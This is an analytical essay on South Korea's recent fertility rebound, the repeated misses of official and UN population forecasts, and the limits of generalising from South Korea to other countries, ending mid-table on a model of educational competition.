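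After that, the tempo effect shrank, while first and second birth rates fell. Yoo and Sobotka saw the falling rates as a break from a pattern in which nearly all women had children and most had two. They published in 2018, the year the TFR dropped below one, so they could not say how much of the later fall was due to delay.

In 2025, mothers' average age at birth rose by 0.2 years to 33.8. Dividing the TFR of 0.80 by 1 − 0.2 gives a rough estimate of 1.0 for what the TFR would have been without this delay. A proper adjustment would treat first, second and third births separately and might give a considerably different result. If the result were close to 1.0, an end to delay would raise the TFR by about 0.2, but underlying fertility would still be a third lower than in 2014.

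### What raised births and what raised the rate

South Korea had an unusually large number of births between 1991 and 1995, when the baby boomers were having children. According to Asia Business Daily's *Total Fertility Rate Hits 0.8 in 2025, Rebounding for Second Year*, each birth year in this "echo boom" generation has more than 700,000 people, compared with 600,000 to 700,000 for each birth year in the late 1980s. As the echo boomers reached their early thirties, the number of women aged 30–34 grew from 1.51 million in 2020 to 1.66 million in 2025.

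News reports often give this as a reason for the rise in fertility. It can explain more births, but it cannot by itself explain a higher TFR, because the TFR is a rate per woman.

Growth in the number of women aged 30–34 has had little effect even on births, because the number of women at other ages has been falling. Lee calculates that in 2024 changes in the number of women across all ages reduced births by 851, while higher birth rates added 9,149. In 2025 births rose by about 16,000. Growth in the number of women aged 30–34 added 2,281 births, but falling numbers at other ages offset nearly all of those 2,281.

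This support will soon disappear. Lee expects the number of women aged 30–34 to grow until at least 2030, but that seems to be a mistake. The women who will be in that age group in 2030 were 25–29 in 2025, when there were 1.56 million of them, and without large-scale immigration their number can't grow. Judging by the size of the generations now in their late twenties, the number of women aged 30–34 should peak around 2026, though the total number of women in their thirties will keep growing for a few more years.

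A better explanation for the higher rate is that couples who postponed their weddings during the pandemic have now married and started families. Newlyweds are much more likely to have a baby than couples who married long ago, so a wave of weddings can raise the birth rate among married women even while the share of women who are married falls. This is consistent with Lee's results for 2024. The rise came mainly from higher birth rates among married women in their thirties, which added 14,465 births, while the continued fall in the share of women who were married reduced births by 8,532.

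Suppose 500 out of 1,000 women are married, 50 of them are newlyweds, and each year 40 per cent of newlyweds and 10 per cent of other wives have a baby. They have 65 babies a year, or 130 per 1,000 married women. If a few years later only 490 are married but 80 of them are newlyweds, they have 73 babies, or 149 per 1,000. The birth rate within marriage has risen by 15 per cent, although fewer women are married and neither newlyweds nor other wives are more likely to have a baby than before.

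The timing also fits. First children born in the third quarter of 2026 arrived on average 2.4 years after their parents married, so many of the parents had married in 2024, when the number of marriages grew by 14.8 per cent. If the delay stays the same, first births should grow more slowly in 2027 and 2028, because marriages grew more slowly in 2025 and 2026.

It is less clear whether the pandemic still explains the marriages themselves. Couples registered more marriages between January and August 2026 than in the same months of any year since 2018, as 김 (2026) reports in *8월 출생아 13% 늘어 7년 만에 최대…증가율은 19년 만에 최고*. Marriages were already declining before the pandemic, so a return to the old trend would have left them below their 2019 level. The larger generation now in its early thirties explains part of the difference. The rest may be a very slow catch-up or a real change in how many people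 marry.

Policy probably raised fertility a little. South Korea now pays parents about $22,000 over a child's first few years, which Works in Progress compares with the cost of raising a child, roughly $15,000 a year for 18 years. Researchers have used differences in bonuses between districts and over time to estimate that a 10 per cent larger bonus raises first births by 0.58 per cent and second births by 0.34 per cent. If the effect grew in proportion, raising first births by a quarter would take a bonus more than five times as large. The TFR rose by a quarter between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, so bonuses are unlikely to account for most of the rise.

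Local successes are hard to interpret. Yeonggwang, a county in South Jeolla that offers up to 35 million won to large families, had a TFR of 1.79 in 2025. But the county has few women of childbearing age, and such payments can attract couples who would have had a child anyway.

Attitudes have become more favourable as well. In a survey by the government's committee on low fertility, the share of people who think one should have children rose from 61.1 per cent in 2024 to 70.8 per cent in 2025. Views of marriage changed less in a larger official survey, where the share who thought that people should marry rose from 52.5 per cent in 2024 to 55.0 per cent in 2026 (이, 2026, *"결혼은 해야죠" 55%로 반등···현실은 '돈·일자리'가 발목*). The 2026 figure is still below the 56.8 per cent of 2014, when the TFR was about 1.2.

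Births had begun to rise by the middle of 2024, so most of the parents must have decided by the end of 2023 to have a child, before these surveys recorded any improvement. People may have become more positive partly because their friends were having children. People's own plans are more modest, with about 58 per cent of unmarried adults intending to marry but only around a third of people aged 19–49 planning or wanting a child (김, 2026, *"결혼은 하고 싶은데 아이는"…미혼 '결혼 의향' 58%·'출산 계획' 35%*).

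### Catch-up or recovery?

If couples are only having the children they postponed, the TFR will fall back once those children are born. Lee thinks it is too early to tell, and suggests watching birth rates by age, births by order, the share of people who are married and the number of children each generation has.

Until 2025, birth rates by age looked like a catch-up after the pandemic. The rate for women aged 35–39 rose by a fifth in two years to the highest on record, while the rate for women aged 25–29 did not rise. The rate at 25–29 then rose from 22.2 per 1,000 in September 2025 to 24.1 in September 2026. Women of that age were at most 23 when the pandemic began, so few of them can have postponed a wedding because of it. If their rate keeps rising, that will be good evidence of a change in behaviour, though it would have to more than double to return to its 2015 level.

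Second births rose by almost 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Some reports treat the fall in their share of all births, from 31.4 to 30.7 per cent, as a bad sign, but the share fell only because first births rose faster, by about 14 per cent, as one would expect soon after a wave of weddings. If the couples who had a first child between 2024 and 2026 go on to have a second as often as earlier parents did, second births should continue to grow over the next few years, after first births level off. Otherwise, the rise in births will have produced mainly one-child families.

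The hardest test is how many children women born around 1990 will have by the end of their childbearing years. By the age of 32, 46.7 per cent of women born in 1983 had had a child, compared with 24.4 per cent of those born in 1992. Women who were still childless at 32 did not make up the difference in the next three years, when 23.5 per cent of those born in 1984 and 19.5 per cent of those born in 1989 had a first child.

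On these figures, about 59 per cent of women born in 1983 were mothers by 35. If women born in 1992 follow the most recent pattern, about 39 per cent of them will be. For them to match the women born in 1983, 46 per cent of those still childless at 32 would need to have a first child by 35, more than twice the latest rate. If the present rise increased the latest rate by half, only 46 per cent of all women born in 1992 would be mothers by 35.

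The latest of these figures are for 2024, so they exclude most of the rise. Women born in 1992 will turn 35 in 2027. The statistics appear about two years late, so the first good measure of how far these women have caught up should come at the end of 2029.

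## Why did forecasts for South Korea miss in both directions?

South Korea's official forecasters kept expecting fertility to recover while it fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. Late in 2023 they became more pessimistic, and within a year births were rising. The national statistical office, Statistics Korea (now the Ministry of Data and Statistics), publishes long-run projections in low, medium and high variants. The next table compares one projected rate from each medium variant with the recorded rate. The last column gives the level at which the office assumed fertility would eventually settle.

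| Published | Projected TFR | Recorded TFR | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1.20 in 2020 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| 2011 | 1.37 in 2022 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 2016 | 1.18 in 2016 (low point) | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| 2019 | 0.86 in 2021 (low point) | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 2021 | 0.70 in 2024 (low point) | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 2023 | 0.65 in 2025 (low point) | 0.80 | 1.08 |

In 2006 and 2011 the office assumed that fertility would never again be as low as it was in 2005, when it was 1.08. From 2016 on, it expected fertility to reach a low point within three years and then rise slowly. The 2016 projection looks more accurate in the table than it was, because the office got that year's rate almost exactly right but expected a rise in 2017, when the rate fell to 1.05.

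The office also adjusted its assumed long-run level to follow recent changes in fertility. It raised the level from 1.28 to 1.42 after fertility recovered from 1.08 to 1.23, then lowered it in every later projection as fertility fell.

The 2006 projection alone missed in both directions. It assumed fertility rates of 1.14 for 2007 and 1.15 for 2010 (Jun and Choi, 2010, *Current Status and Future Challenges of the National Population Projection*), and the recorded rates were about 0.1 higher in both years. By 2020 the projection was too high by 0.36.

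Statistics Korea prepared an update in 2009 but did not publish it, partly because it doubted that the rise in fertility in 2006 and 2007 would last through the global financial crisis. Some of that rise came from couples who wanted a child born in 2007, a Year of the Golden Boar, which they considered lucky. Jun and Choi report that many demographers at the time expected the fertility rate to drop below 1.0 in the near future. The rate stayed near 1.2 for most of the next decade and fell below 1.0 in 2018, so their forecast was too low for years before it came true.

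### The Budget Office drops the rebound

In October 2023 the National Assembly Budget Office, which advises South Korea's parliament on public finances, published a population projection that held the TFR at 0.7, the low that Statistics Korea then expected for 2024, instead of assuming a rebound. According to Asia Economy's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'...*, the Budget Office pointed out that Statistics Korea had predicted a recovery in every projection and that actual rates had fallen short since 2015. The Budget Office also asked for projections in which fertility kept falling.

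The change most affected the projected number of children. The Budget Office projected 3.18 million people under 15 in 2040, half as many as in 2020 and 1.25 million fewer than Statistics Korea had projected.

Repeated misses were a good reason to distrust Statistics Korea's forecasts of a recovery, but a weaker reason to expect no recovery at all. The misses after 2015 all came from one long fall in fertility, so they were not independent evidence. Births began to rise in July 2024, nine months after the Budget Office's report. There had been little warning. Marriages began to recover in 2022, according to KIHASA, a state research institute, but their largest increase came only in 2024.

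In 2021, Statistics Korea expected fertility to reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then rise. In December 2023, it revised the expected low to 0.65 in 2025 (The Japan Times, 2023). The actual low was 0.72 in 2023, so the office had replaced a nearly correct forecast with a more pessimistic one just before fertility began to rise.

The Budget Office dropped the rebound and assumed a constant rate, which was 0.10 too low for 2025. Statistics Korea's new medium variant postponed the rebound and was 0.15 too low, so dropping it led to a smaller error, at least at first. Neither office could reliably tell when the fall would end.

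### Was the "optimistic" projection really the high one?

Press reports compare the recent rise with the government's "optimistic" projection, which is the high variant, according to Asia Economy's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. The figures confirm this, though the label could be misleading because the medium variant also includes a recovery. The high rates below come from The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*, and the medium rate for 2026 comes from Time.

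| Year | Medium variant (2023) | High variant (2023) | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2026 | 0.68 | 0.80 | about 0.90 |

The recorded rate has therefore risen above all three variants, since the low variant is below the medium one by construction. Births in 2025 were also 16 per cent higher than projected. Statistics Korea had projected about 220,000, according to JIBS's *2072년 생산연령인구 1,658명까지↓*, and The Korea Times reports 254,300.

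In the medium variant, the TFR passes 1.0 only after 2036, according to *Population forecast to drop below 50 million by 2033*. If the TFR rose in a straight line from 0.68 in 2026, it would reach 0.90 in about 2033, so the current rate is about seven years ahead of the medium path. It may not stay ahead if the rise is only a catch-up.

The range between the low and high variants was too narrow in both directions. For 2022, the low variant of the 2011 projection was 1.00, well above the recorded 0.78. The 2023 projection was too low only two years after publication, when the recorded rate for 2025 exceeded its high variant.

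Statistics Korea warned that its results depended on assumptions and would become less certain with time, as The Korea Times' *Korea's population projected to shrink to 36 mil. by 2072* reports. Its projections put the population in 2072 at 42.8 million in the high variant, 36.2 million in the medium and 30.1 million in the low. News reports usually lead with the medium figure, and many readers will take it for a forecast.

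### The United Nations' projections

The UN's projections for South Korea were also too high for years. The next table shows the average TFR that four revisions projected for 2020–25. The recorded average was about 0.78.

| UN revision | Low variant | Medium variant |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| 2015 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| 2017 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 2019 | 0.58 | 1.08 |

Even the low variant was too high in the first three revisions. For the 2019 revision, the recorded rate was between the two variants, somewhat closer to the low one.

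The UN still projects that fertility will recover, reaching 1.0 by the middle of the century and 1.3 by 2100, while the population shrinks from 52 million to 22 million (Our World in Data, *South Korea's population is set to shrink*, 2026). Fertility rises in the projection because the UN's model moves it towards a long-run level. In 2024, researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study objected in *The Lancet* that the UN was projecting increases even for countries where fertility showed no sign of rising, such as South Korea.

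The rate began to rise that same year. If it rose in a straight line from the UN's 0.73 in 2024 to 1.0 in 2050, it would not reach 0.90 until about 2040. But a wave of weddings after the pandemic explains much of the actual rise, so the rise is weak evidence for the UN's long-run level. The researchers' objection was reasonable at the time, and a model can correctly predict the direction of a change without identifying its cause.

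### Extinction by 2750

In 2014 the National Assembly Research Service calculated that if the TFR stayed at its 2013 level of 1.19, South Korea's population would shrink from 50 million to 20 million by 2100 and die out by 2750. Within a few years the TFR had fallen well below 1.19, so the condition did not hold.

Terbush's news article, *South Koreans will become extinct by 2750*, reported the assumption of a constant rate and cautioned that fertility could rise. But the headline changed the condition slightly by adding "unless they start having more babies", which implies that extinction is the default outcome. The original calculation gives no reason to expect the rate to stay at 1.19 for more than seven centuries.

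Even on that assumption, the precise extinction date has little meaning. A population that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year never quite reaches zero, so the date depends on when the forecaster stops counting. If replacement fertility is 2.09 and generations are 31 years apart, a TFR of 1.19 eventually makes a population shrink by 1.8 per cent a year. At that rate, a population of 20 million in 2100 would fall to about 150 by 2750.

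The date also depends heavily on the assumed fertility rate. A population of 20 million would fall to 150 people in 650 years at a TFR of 1.19, in about 434 years at 0.90 and in about 344 years at 0.72. The rise in the TFR since 2023 would postpone "extinction" by about 90 years, even though it gives no new information about the twenty-fifth century.

### "South Korea is over"

In 2025, Kurzgesagt, a German YouTube channel that makes animated explainers, released a film called *South Korea is over*. The title is an unconditional prediction, but some of the script is conditional. The narrator says that if fertility stays as it is, 100 South Koreans will have 36 children, who will have 13, who will have 5. The film also mentions that births rose in 2024.

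The video's description of 2060 is easier to mistake for a forecast. The narrator says that the population "will have shrunk by 30%" and that half of South Koreans will be over 65. These figures assume the low variant of the UN's 2024 revision. The narrator names that scenario beforehand, but viewers could remember the figures and forget the assumption.

The film justifies the low variant by its recent accuracy. The UN's record up to 2019 supports this, because the low variant was closer than the medium one in all four revisions in the table above. But the low variant is half a child below the medium one in the long run, which gave 0.9 when the medium variant was 1.4 and gives about 0.5 now that the medium variant reaches only 1.0 by mid-century. The past success of a projection of 0.9 is not a reason to expect 0.5, and South Korea's rate has since risen.

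The sum about great-grandchildren is popular because it needs only one number:

great-grandchildren of 100 people = 100 × (TFR/2)³

Dividing by two accounts for each child having two parents. Cubing applies the same rate to three generations and greatly magnifies small changes.

| TFR | Where the rate comes from | Great-grandchildren of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Budget Office's assumption | 4.3 |
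| 0.72 | 2023 | 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 2024 | 5.3 |
| 0.80 | 2025 | 6.4 |
| 0.90 | Third quarter of 2026 | 9.1 |

The TFR rose by a quarter between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. The hundred-year calculation cubes the TFR, so its result nearly doubled (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), which is too large a change for three years of new data.

Yearly rates are also subject to the tempo effect. The economist Jisoo Hwang found that women born between 1981 and 1985 had about 1.2 children each by age 39. At that rate, 100 people would have about 22 great-grandchildren. Younger women will probably have fewer children, so 22 is too high as a forecast. At the rough tempo-adjusted rate of 1.0 for 2025, 100 people would have 12.5 great-grandchildren.

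Finally, fertility can change from one generation to the next. South Korea's TFR fell from 1.67 to 0.75 in the thirty years to 2024, about one generation. If today's parents have 0.8 children per woman, their children have 1.0 and their grandchildren have 1.3, roughly as the UN assumes, then 100 people will have 13 great-grandchildren. Every version of the calculation gives a much smaller generation than today's, but the size of the fall depends mostly on fertility rates that nobody has observed yet.

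### What the forecasters got right

Forecasts of ageing have been far more accurate than forecasts of fertility. The next table compares Statistics Korea's 2006 projection of the 2020 age structure with the actual one. The actual shares are calculated from figures in Asia Economy's reports, including Son's *Population of South Korea at 38 Million in 2070*.

| Age group | Projected share in 2020 | Actual share in 2020 |
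|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 15–64 | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| 65 and over | 15.6% | 15.7% |

Everyone aged 15 or over in 2020 had been born by the time of the projection, so only deaths and migration could change their number. The projected number of children was close partly by luck, because fertility was higher than Statistics Korea expected for about ten years and then lower, and the two errors roughly offset each other.

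The 2011 projection shows the same contrast without that luck. Its medium variant projected 450,000 births in 2022, with 17.2 per cent of the population aged 65 or over. The actual figures were 246,000 births and 17.4 per cent. Asia Economy correctly reports that ageing outpaced even the fastest scenario, but the older share was only 0.2 percentage points above the medium variant. The shortfall in births probably explains some of that gap, because fewer children make older people a larger share of the population.

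South Korea's population has continued to age while births have risen. Financial News (2026) reports that in the 2025 census, people aged 65 and over made up a record 20.7 per cent of the population, and the working-age share fell below 70 per cent for the first time. Edaily's *7년만에 출산율 0.9명대 기대…고령화 막기엔 역부족* (2026) describes the rebound in births as too small to stop ageing. The additional babies cannot join the workforce for about two decades.

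The number of older people can be predicted much further ahead. In the official medium projection, the population aged 65 and over grows from 9.9 million in 2024 to 17.2 million in 2040 (Kim 2025, *Low Fertility Rate and Policy Responses in Korea*). Everyone who will be in that age group in 2040 was born by 1975. The same projection puts the number of children under 15 in 2040 at 3.9 million, compared with the Budget Office's 3.2 million, and all of those children will be born after 2024.

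Even the older population's share of the total eventually becomes uncertain, because it depends on how many younger people there are. In the medium variant, 17.3 million people are aged 65 or over in 2072, which is 47.7 per cent of the population. The same number would be 40 per cent in the high variant and 57 per cent in the low one.

The small generations already born also limit how quickly births can recover. About 112,000 of the 230,000 babies born in 2023 were girls. If the generations around them are of similar size, women from these generations would have roughly 101,000 babies a year in the early 2050s at a TFR of 0.9, 146,000 at 1.3 and 235,000 at 2.1. Apart from migration, the number of potential mothers is nearly certain, but births could more than double depending on fertility. Even at the replacement level of 2.1, births would be only about a third of the 700,000 or more a year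 in the early 1990s.

The film's most reliable claim is about this kind of momentum. Even if fertility had jumped to 2.1 immediately, there would be only about 1.5 people of working age for each person aged 65 or over in 2060, down from 3.7 in 2024. A change in fertility between 0.7 and 0.9 can't alter that outlook much.

Total population has been harder to predict than ageing, mainly because of migration. In 2006 Statistics Korea expected the population to peak at 49.3 million in 2018. The population was 51.8 million in 2020, even though fertility had fallen far below the assumed rate. The office had assumed that tens of thousands more people would leave than arrive each year, but by 2008 arrivals exceeded departures. People also lived longer than the office had assumed.

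In 2019 the statistics office expected the population to peak in 2028, but in 2021 it concluded that the peak had already come in 2020. The census total fell to 51.69 million in 2022, then rose for three years to reach 51.82 million in 2025. Deaths exceeded births by about 109,000 in 2025, so immigration must explain that year's growth.

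## What can South Korea tell us about other countries?

Even a perfect forecast for South Korea would be of little use elsewhere unless we had reason to expect other countries to resemble it. Commentators who generalise without such a reason tend to make one of three errors. The first, the fallacy of composition, is to infer that what is true of a part is true of the whole. The second, hasty generalisation, is to infer from one case to a whole class. The third is to choose a case because it is extreme and then treat it as typical.

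### From a part to the whole

Thairath Online's *South Koreas Birth Rate Rises for Second Consecutive Year* (2026) reports that South Korea's TFR rose to 0.80 in 2025. The headline goes on to call this a sign of a "Possible End to Global Population Crisis". Set out as an argument, this becomes:

1. Fertility is rising in South Korea.
2. South Korea is part of the world.
3. Therefore, fertility may soon rise in the world as a whole.

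The conclusion doesn't follow, because a part can change a great deal while the whole hardly changes. South Korea has about 0.6 per cent of the world's people. If its TFR falls from 1.2 to 0.7 and nothing changes elsewhere, the world's TFR falls by

0.006 × (1.2 − 0.7) = 0.003

Counting births gives much the same result. At a TFR of 1.2 instead of 0.72, South Korea would have had about 383,000 births in 2023 instead of 230,000. The difference is 0.12 per cent of the world's 132 million births, and 0.12 per cent of the world's TFR of 2.25 is again about 0.003. The recent rise has an even smaller effect on the world's TFR. Even if South Korea's TFR went straight from 0.90 to replacement, the world's would rise by less than 0.01.

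Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound. For example, if every country had a TFR below 2.1, the world's TFR would have to be below 2.1 too. But that inference requires information about every country, not just one.

The world's fertility rate can also follow a different trend from nearly all the national rates that make it up. It is an average weighted by each country's number of women of childbearing age. High-fertility countries have growing numbers of young women, so their weight increases. The next table shows an invented world with two groups of countries at two dates thirty years apart.

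| Group | Share of women at start | TFR at start | Share of women after 30 years | TFR after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fertility | 75% | 1.6 | 65% | 1.4 |
| High fertility | 25% | 4.6 | 35% | 3.6 |
| World | 100% | 2.35 | 100% | 2.17 |

The TFR falls by 0.2 in one group and by 1.0 in the other, but the world's TFR falls by only 0.18, less than in either group. If the groups' shares had not changed, it would have fallen by 0.40. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner describe a similar division in the real world, with fertility still high in Africa and at or below replacement elsewhere. The world's TFR can therefore fall slowly even if fertility is falling fast almost everywhere.

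### From one case to a class

An article in UnHerd, a British online magazine, argues that South Korean parents bear unusually heavy burdens, including private tuition, long working hours and expensive housing. It finds milder versions of these in Britain and concludes that the British must lighten the load on parents to avoid the same fate. The underlying argument is:

1. South Korean parents bear very heavy burdens.
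2. South Korea has very low fertility.
3. Therefore, heavy burdens on parents are what lowers fertility in rich countries.

Even if the burdens do explain South Korea's low fertility, we can't conclude that they explain low fertility in rich countries in general, because fertility may have fallen for other reasons elsewhere. Finns, for example, work short hours and few of their children have private tutors, yet Finland's TFR fell by 0.58 between 2010 and 2023, compared with 0.51 in South Korea.

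The premises are also weak evidence about South Korea itself. A single country has thousands of characteristics, any of which could explain its low fertility. The Japan Times' *South Korea's baby bust* (2025) lists education, employment, housing, the cost of raising children and gender norms as the main causes that recent studies identify. All of these have changed in Japan too, where the TFR is 1.2, so they can explain South Korea's lower rate only if they are stronger there or have a larger effect. The economist Scott Sumner similarly objects on Econlib that being unable to afford children doesn't explain why Koreans have fewer than the equally rich Japanese.

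One case can, however, refute a general claim. South Korea shows that fertility in a large, peaceful and prosperous country can stay below one child per woman for several years.

### Choosing a case because it is extreme

South Korea gets attention because its fertility rate has been so low. Jhoo (2026), in *Modest rebound in births in Korea's capital offers glimmer of hope*, calls it "the poster child for the global demographic crisis". Sumner wrote in 2022 that people should stop talking about Japan's birth rate and start talking about Korea's, which had just reached a record low. If commentators always switch to the country with the lowest rate, their example will always be worse than most countries' experience.

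The argument usually goes:

1. South Korea has the lowest fertility in the world.
2. Its TFR fell by 0.5.
3. Therefore, other low-fertility countries should expect a fall of about 0.5.

This ignores regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result in one case to go with a less extreme result in a related one. Suppose that low-fertility countries changed by −0.30 on average and South Korea by −0.50. If the changes vary by about the same amount in each country, the best guess for another country is

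group average + correlation × (South Korea's change − group average)

With a correlation of 0.3 between countries, the estimate is −0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.20), or −0.36, which is only 0.06 lower than it would be without South Korea's experience. The next table shows how the estimate depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between countries | Best guess for another country |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.36 |
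| 0.67 | −0.43 |
| 1 | −0.50 |

We could expect fertility in other countries to fall as much as South Korea's only if the correlation between countries were perfect. Keilman and Pham found the correlation of 0.67 for five-year forecast errors among five European countries where fertility fell together, so it is probably too high for countries on different continents. In Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's one-factor model, the current decline comes from separate national trends, which also suggests that one country's path is a limited guide to another's.

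The formula gives South Korea too much weight if the forecaster chose it because of its large fall. If 30 countries had independent changes drawn from a bell curve with an average of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the largest fall would typically be about 0.50, two standard deviations from the average. A forecaster who picked out the country with that fall afterwards would learn nothing about the other 29.

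The numbers above are invented. In the real data, South Korea's fertility is extremely low, but its recent fall is not extreme. Between 2010 and 2023 the TFR fell by more in China (0.69), Chile (0.68) and Finland (0.58) than in South Korea (0.51). In proportion, South Korea's fall was about the same as China's and larger than Chile's or Finland's. A forecaster can judge how far fertility can fall in a decade or so without using South Korea, because it fell by similar amounts in several less unusual countries.

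### The case for South Korea as an early sign

UnHerd calls South Korea "the canary in the coal mine". A canary warns miners because it breathes the same air and collapses sooner. So the comparison works only if the causes of South Korea's low fertility are also present in other countries and South Korea has merely reacted to them earlier or more strongly.

In *Is S. Korea's incredible shrinking population our future?* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2023), the columnist Ross Douthat treats South Korea as a warning about what is possible, though he doesn't expect even South Korea's fertility rate to stay at 0.7 for decades. He lists four things that set the country apart: brutal academic competition, a clash between conservative family norms and rapid modernisation, a conservatism that is more Confucian than religious, and an intense gaming culture. But each, he observes, looks like an exaggeration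 of something in the United States.

Works in Progress likewise finds that most of the causes are familiar from the West but more extreme in South Korea. The cost of raising a child to 18 is 7.8 times GDP per head in South Korea and 4.1 times in the United States. South Koreans work 1,865 hours a year, Americans 1,736 and Swedes 1,431. About 43 per cent of South Korean women aged 15–49 are married, compared with 52 per cent of American women. If these pressures grow elsewhere, it is reasonable to expect fertility to fall further there.

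There is also some evidence that other countries are following South Korea. Taiwan and Singapore now have fertility rates below one, and China's is about one. In 2024, Chile, Italy and Japan all had rates between 1.1 and 1.25, roughly the same as South Korea's in 2015, eight years before it reached 0.72.

Italy and Japan have had fertility rates between about 1.2 and 1.5 for three decades without falling to 0.7 as South Korea did, so a rate of 1.2 does not reliably lead to 0.7. South Korea also hasn't usually been ahead of other countries. Its fertility fell below 2.1 in 1984, long after Japan's, Finland's and Italy's. The steep falls in Chile, China and Finland since 2010 happened at about the same time as South Korea's, so South Korea's fall was not an early sign of theirs.

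The essay *Fertility rates are falling in the rich world* describes South Korea as the extreme edge of a worldwide trend, and attributes this to the country being almost entirely urban. Urbanisation could spread to other countries. But United Nations figures for 2018 put the urban share of the population at about 81 per cent in South Korea, 87 per cent in Sweden and 92 per cent in Japan, so urbanisation can't explain why South Korea has the lowest fertility rate of the three.

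South Korea is more convincing as an early sign of the consequences of low fertility. Many countries will have to support more old people with fewer workers, South Korea sooner and to a greater degree than most. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects South Korea's public spending on health, long-term care and pensions to more than double, to 17.4 per cent of GDP by 2060. The United Nations projects that the country will lose a third of its population in less than half a century. Conversable Economist knows of no country that has done so without war, famine or a similar disaster. Even countries whose fertility never falls so low can learn from how South Korea's pension system and labour market cope.

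### Does low fertility spread between countries?

If low fertility is contagious, South Korea could influence other countries directly. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner test for contagion in the historical transition from high to low fertility. For each year, they estimate the probability that fertility starts to decline in each country where the decline has not yet begun. They then check how much the estimates improve when the model includes declines that have already started elsewhere.

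Income alone predicts the timing of transitions poorly. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing the overall average, is 0.079. Adding a population-weighted count of earlier transitions worldwide raises the fit to 0.360, and distinguishing between near and distant countries raises it to 0.397. The next table shows the additional effect of earlier transitions in countries that are close geographically, linguistically or both, compared with countries that are close in neither way.

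| Where fertility had already begun to fall | Coefficient | Odds of starting multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Countries close in both place and language | 1.089 | 2.97 |
| Countries close in place only | 0.022 | 1.02 |
| Countries close in language only | 0.008 | 1.01 |

The last column shows how the odds of starting in a given year change when the weighted count rises by one. Only countries close in both place and language make a clear difference. The estimates for the other two are close to zero and imprecise. This fits the idea that people copy the small families of others they can meet and understand.

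The estimates can't prove that the behaviour itself spreads. Neighbours who speak related languages also tend to share religions, institutions and trading partners, so the same causes may reach them at similar times. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner also try a simpler model that uses only each country's geographic and linguistic distance from Great Britain. It fits slightly better, at 0.412. We therefore can't tell from these data whether low fertility passed from neighbour to neighbour or spread outwards with industrialisation.

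A more important limit is that the estimates concern when fertility starts to fall, not how far it falls, and Japan, Italy and Chile all began their declines long ago. The results do not imply that a fall from 1.2 to 0.7 in one country makes the same fall more likely in another. Even if they did, South Korea would be unlikely to set off such falls elsewhere, because Korean is not closely related to the languages of China, Japan and Taiwan. North Korea may be the only country close to South Korea in both geography and language.

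### Six countries compared

How far South Korea's experience applies to other countries depends on whether they share the conditions that produced it. The next table compares six countries. The South Korean figures for marriage and working hours come from Works in Progress. The growth figures are based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the rest are approximate values from official statistics of the early 2020s.

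| Country | Births outside marriage | Children per woman born within marriage | Hours worked per worker per year | GDP per head in 1990 (1950 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3% | 0.7 | 1,865 | 10 |
| Taiwan | 4% | 0.8 | 2,000 | 11 |
| Japan | 2% | 1.2 | 1,600 | 10 |
| Italy | 42% | 0.7 | 1,700 | 5 |
| Finland | 48% | 0.7 | 1,500 | 4 |
| Chile | 75% | 0.3 | 1,900 | under 2 |

The third column shows each country's TFR for 2024 multiplied by the share of births to married mothers. By this measure, South Korea is level with Italy and Finland and well above Chile. Births outside marriage account for nearly all of the TFR gap between South Korea and these three countries. A decline in marriage therefore reduces births much more directly in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan than in Italy, Finland and Chile. However, South Korea would not necessarily have Finland's fertility if its people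 approved of unmarried parents, since many Finnish couples would presumably marry if they had to.

Working hours are a poor guide to fertility in this group. Taiwan and Chile have the longest hours and, after South Korea, the lowest fertility rates, as one would expect if long hours discourage parenthood. But Finland's TFR is only 0.08 higher than Italy's, even though its hours are far shorter.

Economic growth matters because Goldin argues that rapid growth changed women's opportunities faster than it changed men's expectations of them. The three East Asian economies grew about tenfold in forty years, and Taiwan fits the argument as well as South Korea does. Chile doesn't fit, because its TFR is now lower than Japan's even though its income per head less than doubled over the same period.

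Childlessness is common in several of these countries, but its history differs. More than a quarter of Japanese women born in the mid-1970s never had a child, compared with about a fifth of Finnish women of that age and a little over a fifth of Italian women born around 1980. In South Korea, nearly all women became mothers until recently. At its current first-birth rates, 45 per cent of women would remain childless, more than in Japan or Finland. In Chile, childlessness used to be rare, and much of Latin America's recent fertility decline came from younger and less educated women having fewer births, a very different process from South Korea's retreat from marriage.

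Taiwan is the only one of the five that resembles South Korea in nearly every respect, though Japan shares its marriage customs and rapid economic growth. Finland and Chile have much less in common with South Korea, so explanations of its low fertility are harder to apply to them. But Chile reached a TFR of 1.14 with three quarters of births outside marriage and without East Asia's rapid economic growth, so a country can't assume that being unlike South Korea protects it from very low fertility.

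### Which causes could travel?

Competition over schooling is one of the likelier candidates. Hannusch and Yum set out a model in which parents care about how many children they have and how successful each child is compared with other children. When all parents behave alike, the number of children per family is proportional to

N − Q / (1 − χ)

Here N is how much parents value the number of children they have, Q is how much they value each child's success, and χ is how much they judge that success against other people's children, from 0 (not at all) to just under 1. The next table uses invented values of 0.5 for N and 0.2 for Q.

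| Strength of comparison (χ) | N − Q / (1 − χ) | Fertility compared with χ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 33% |

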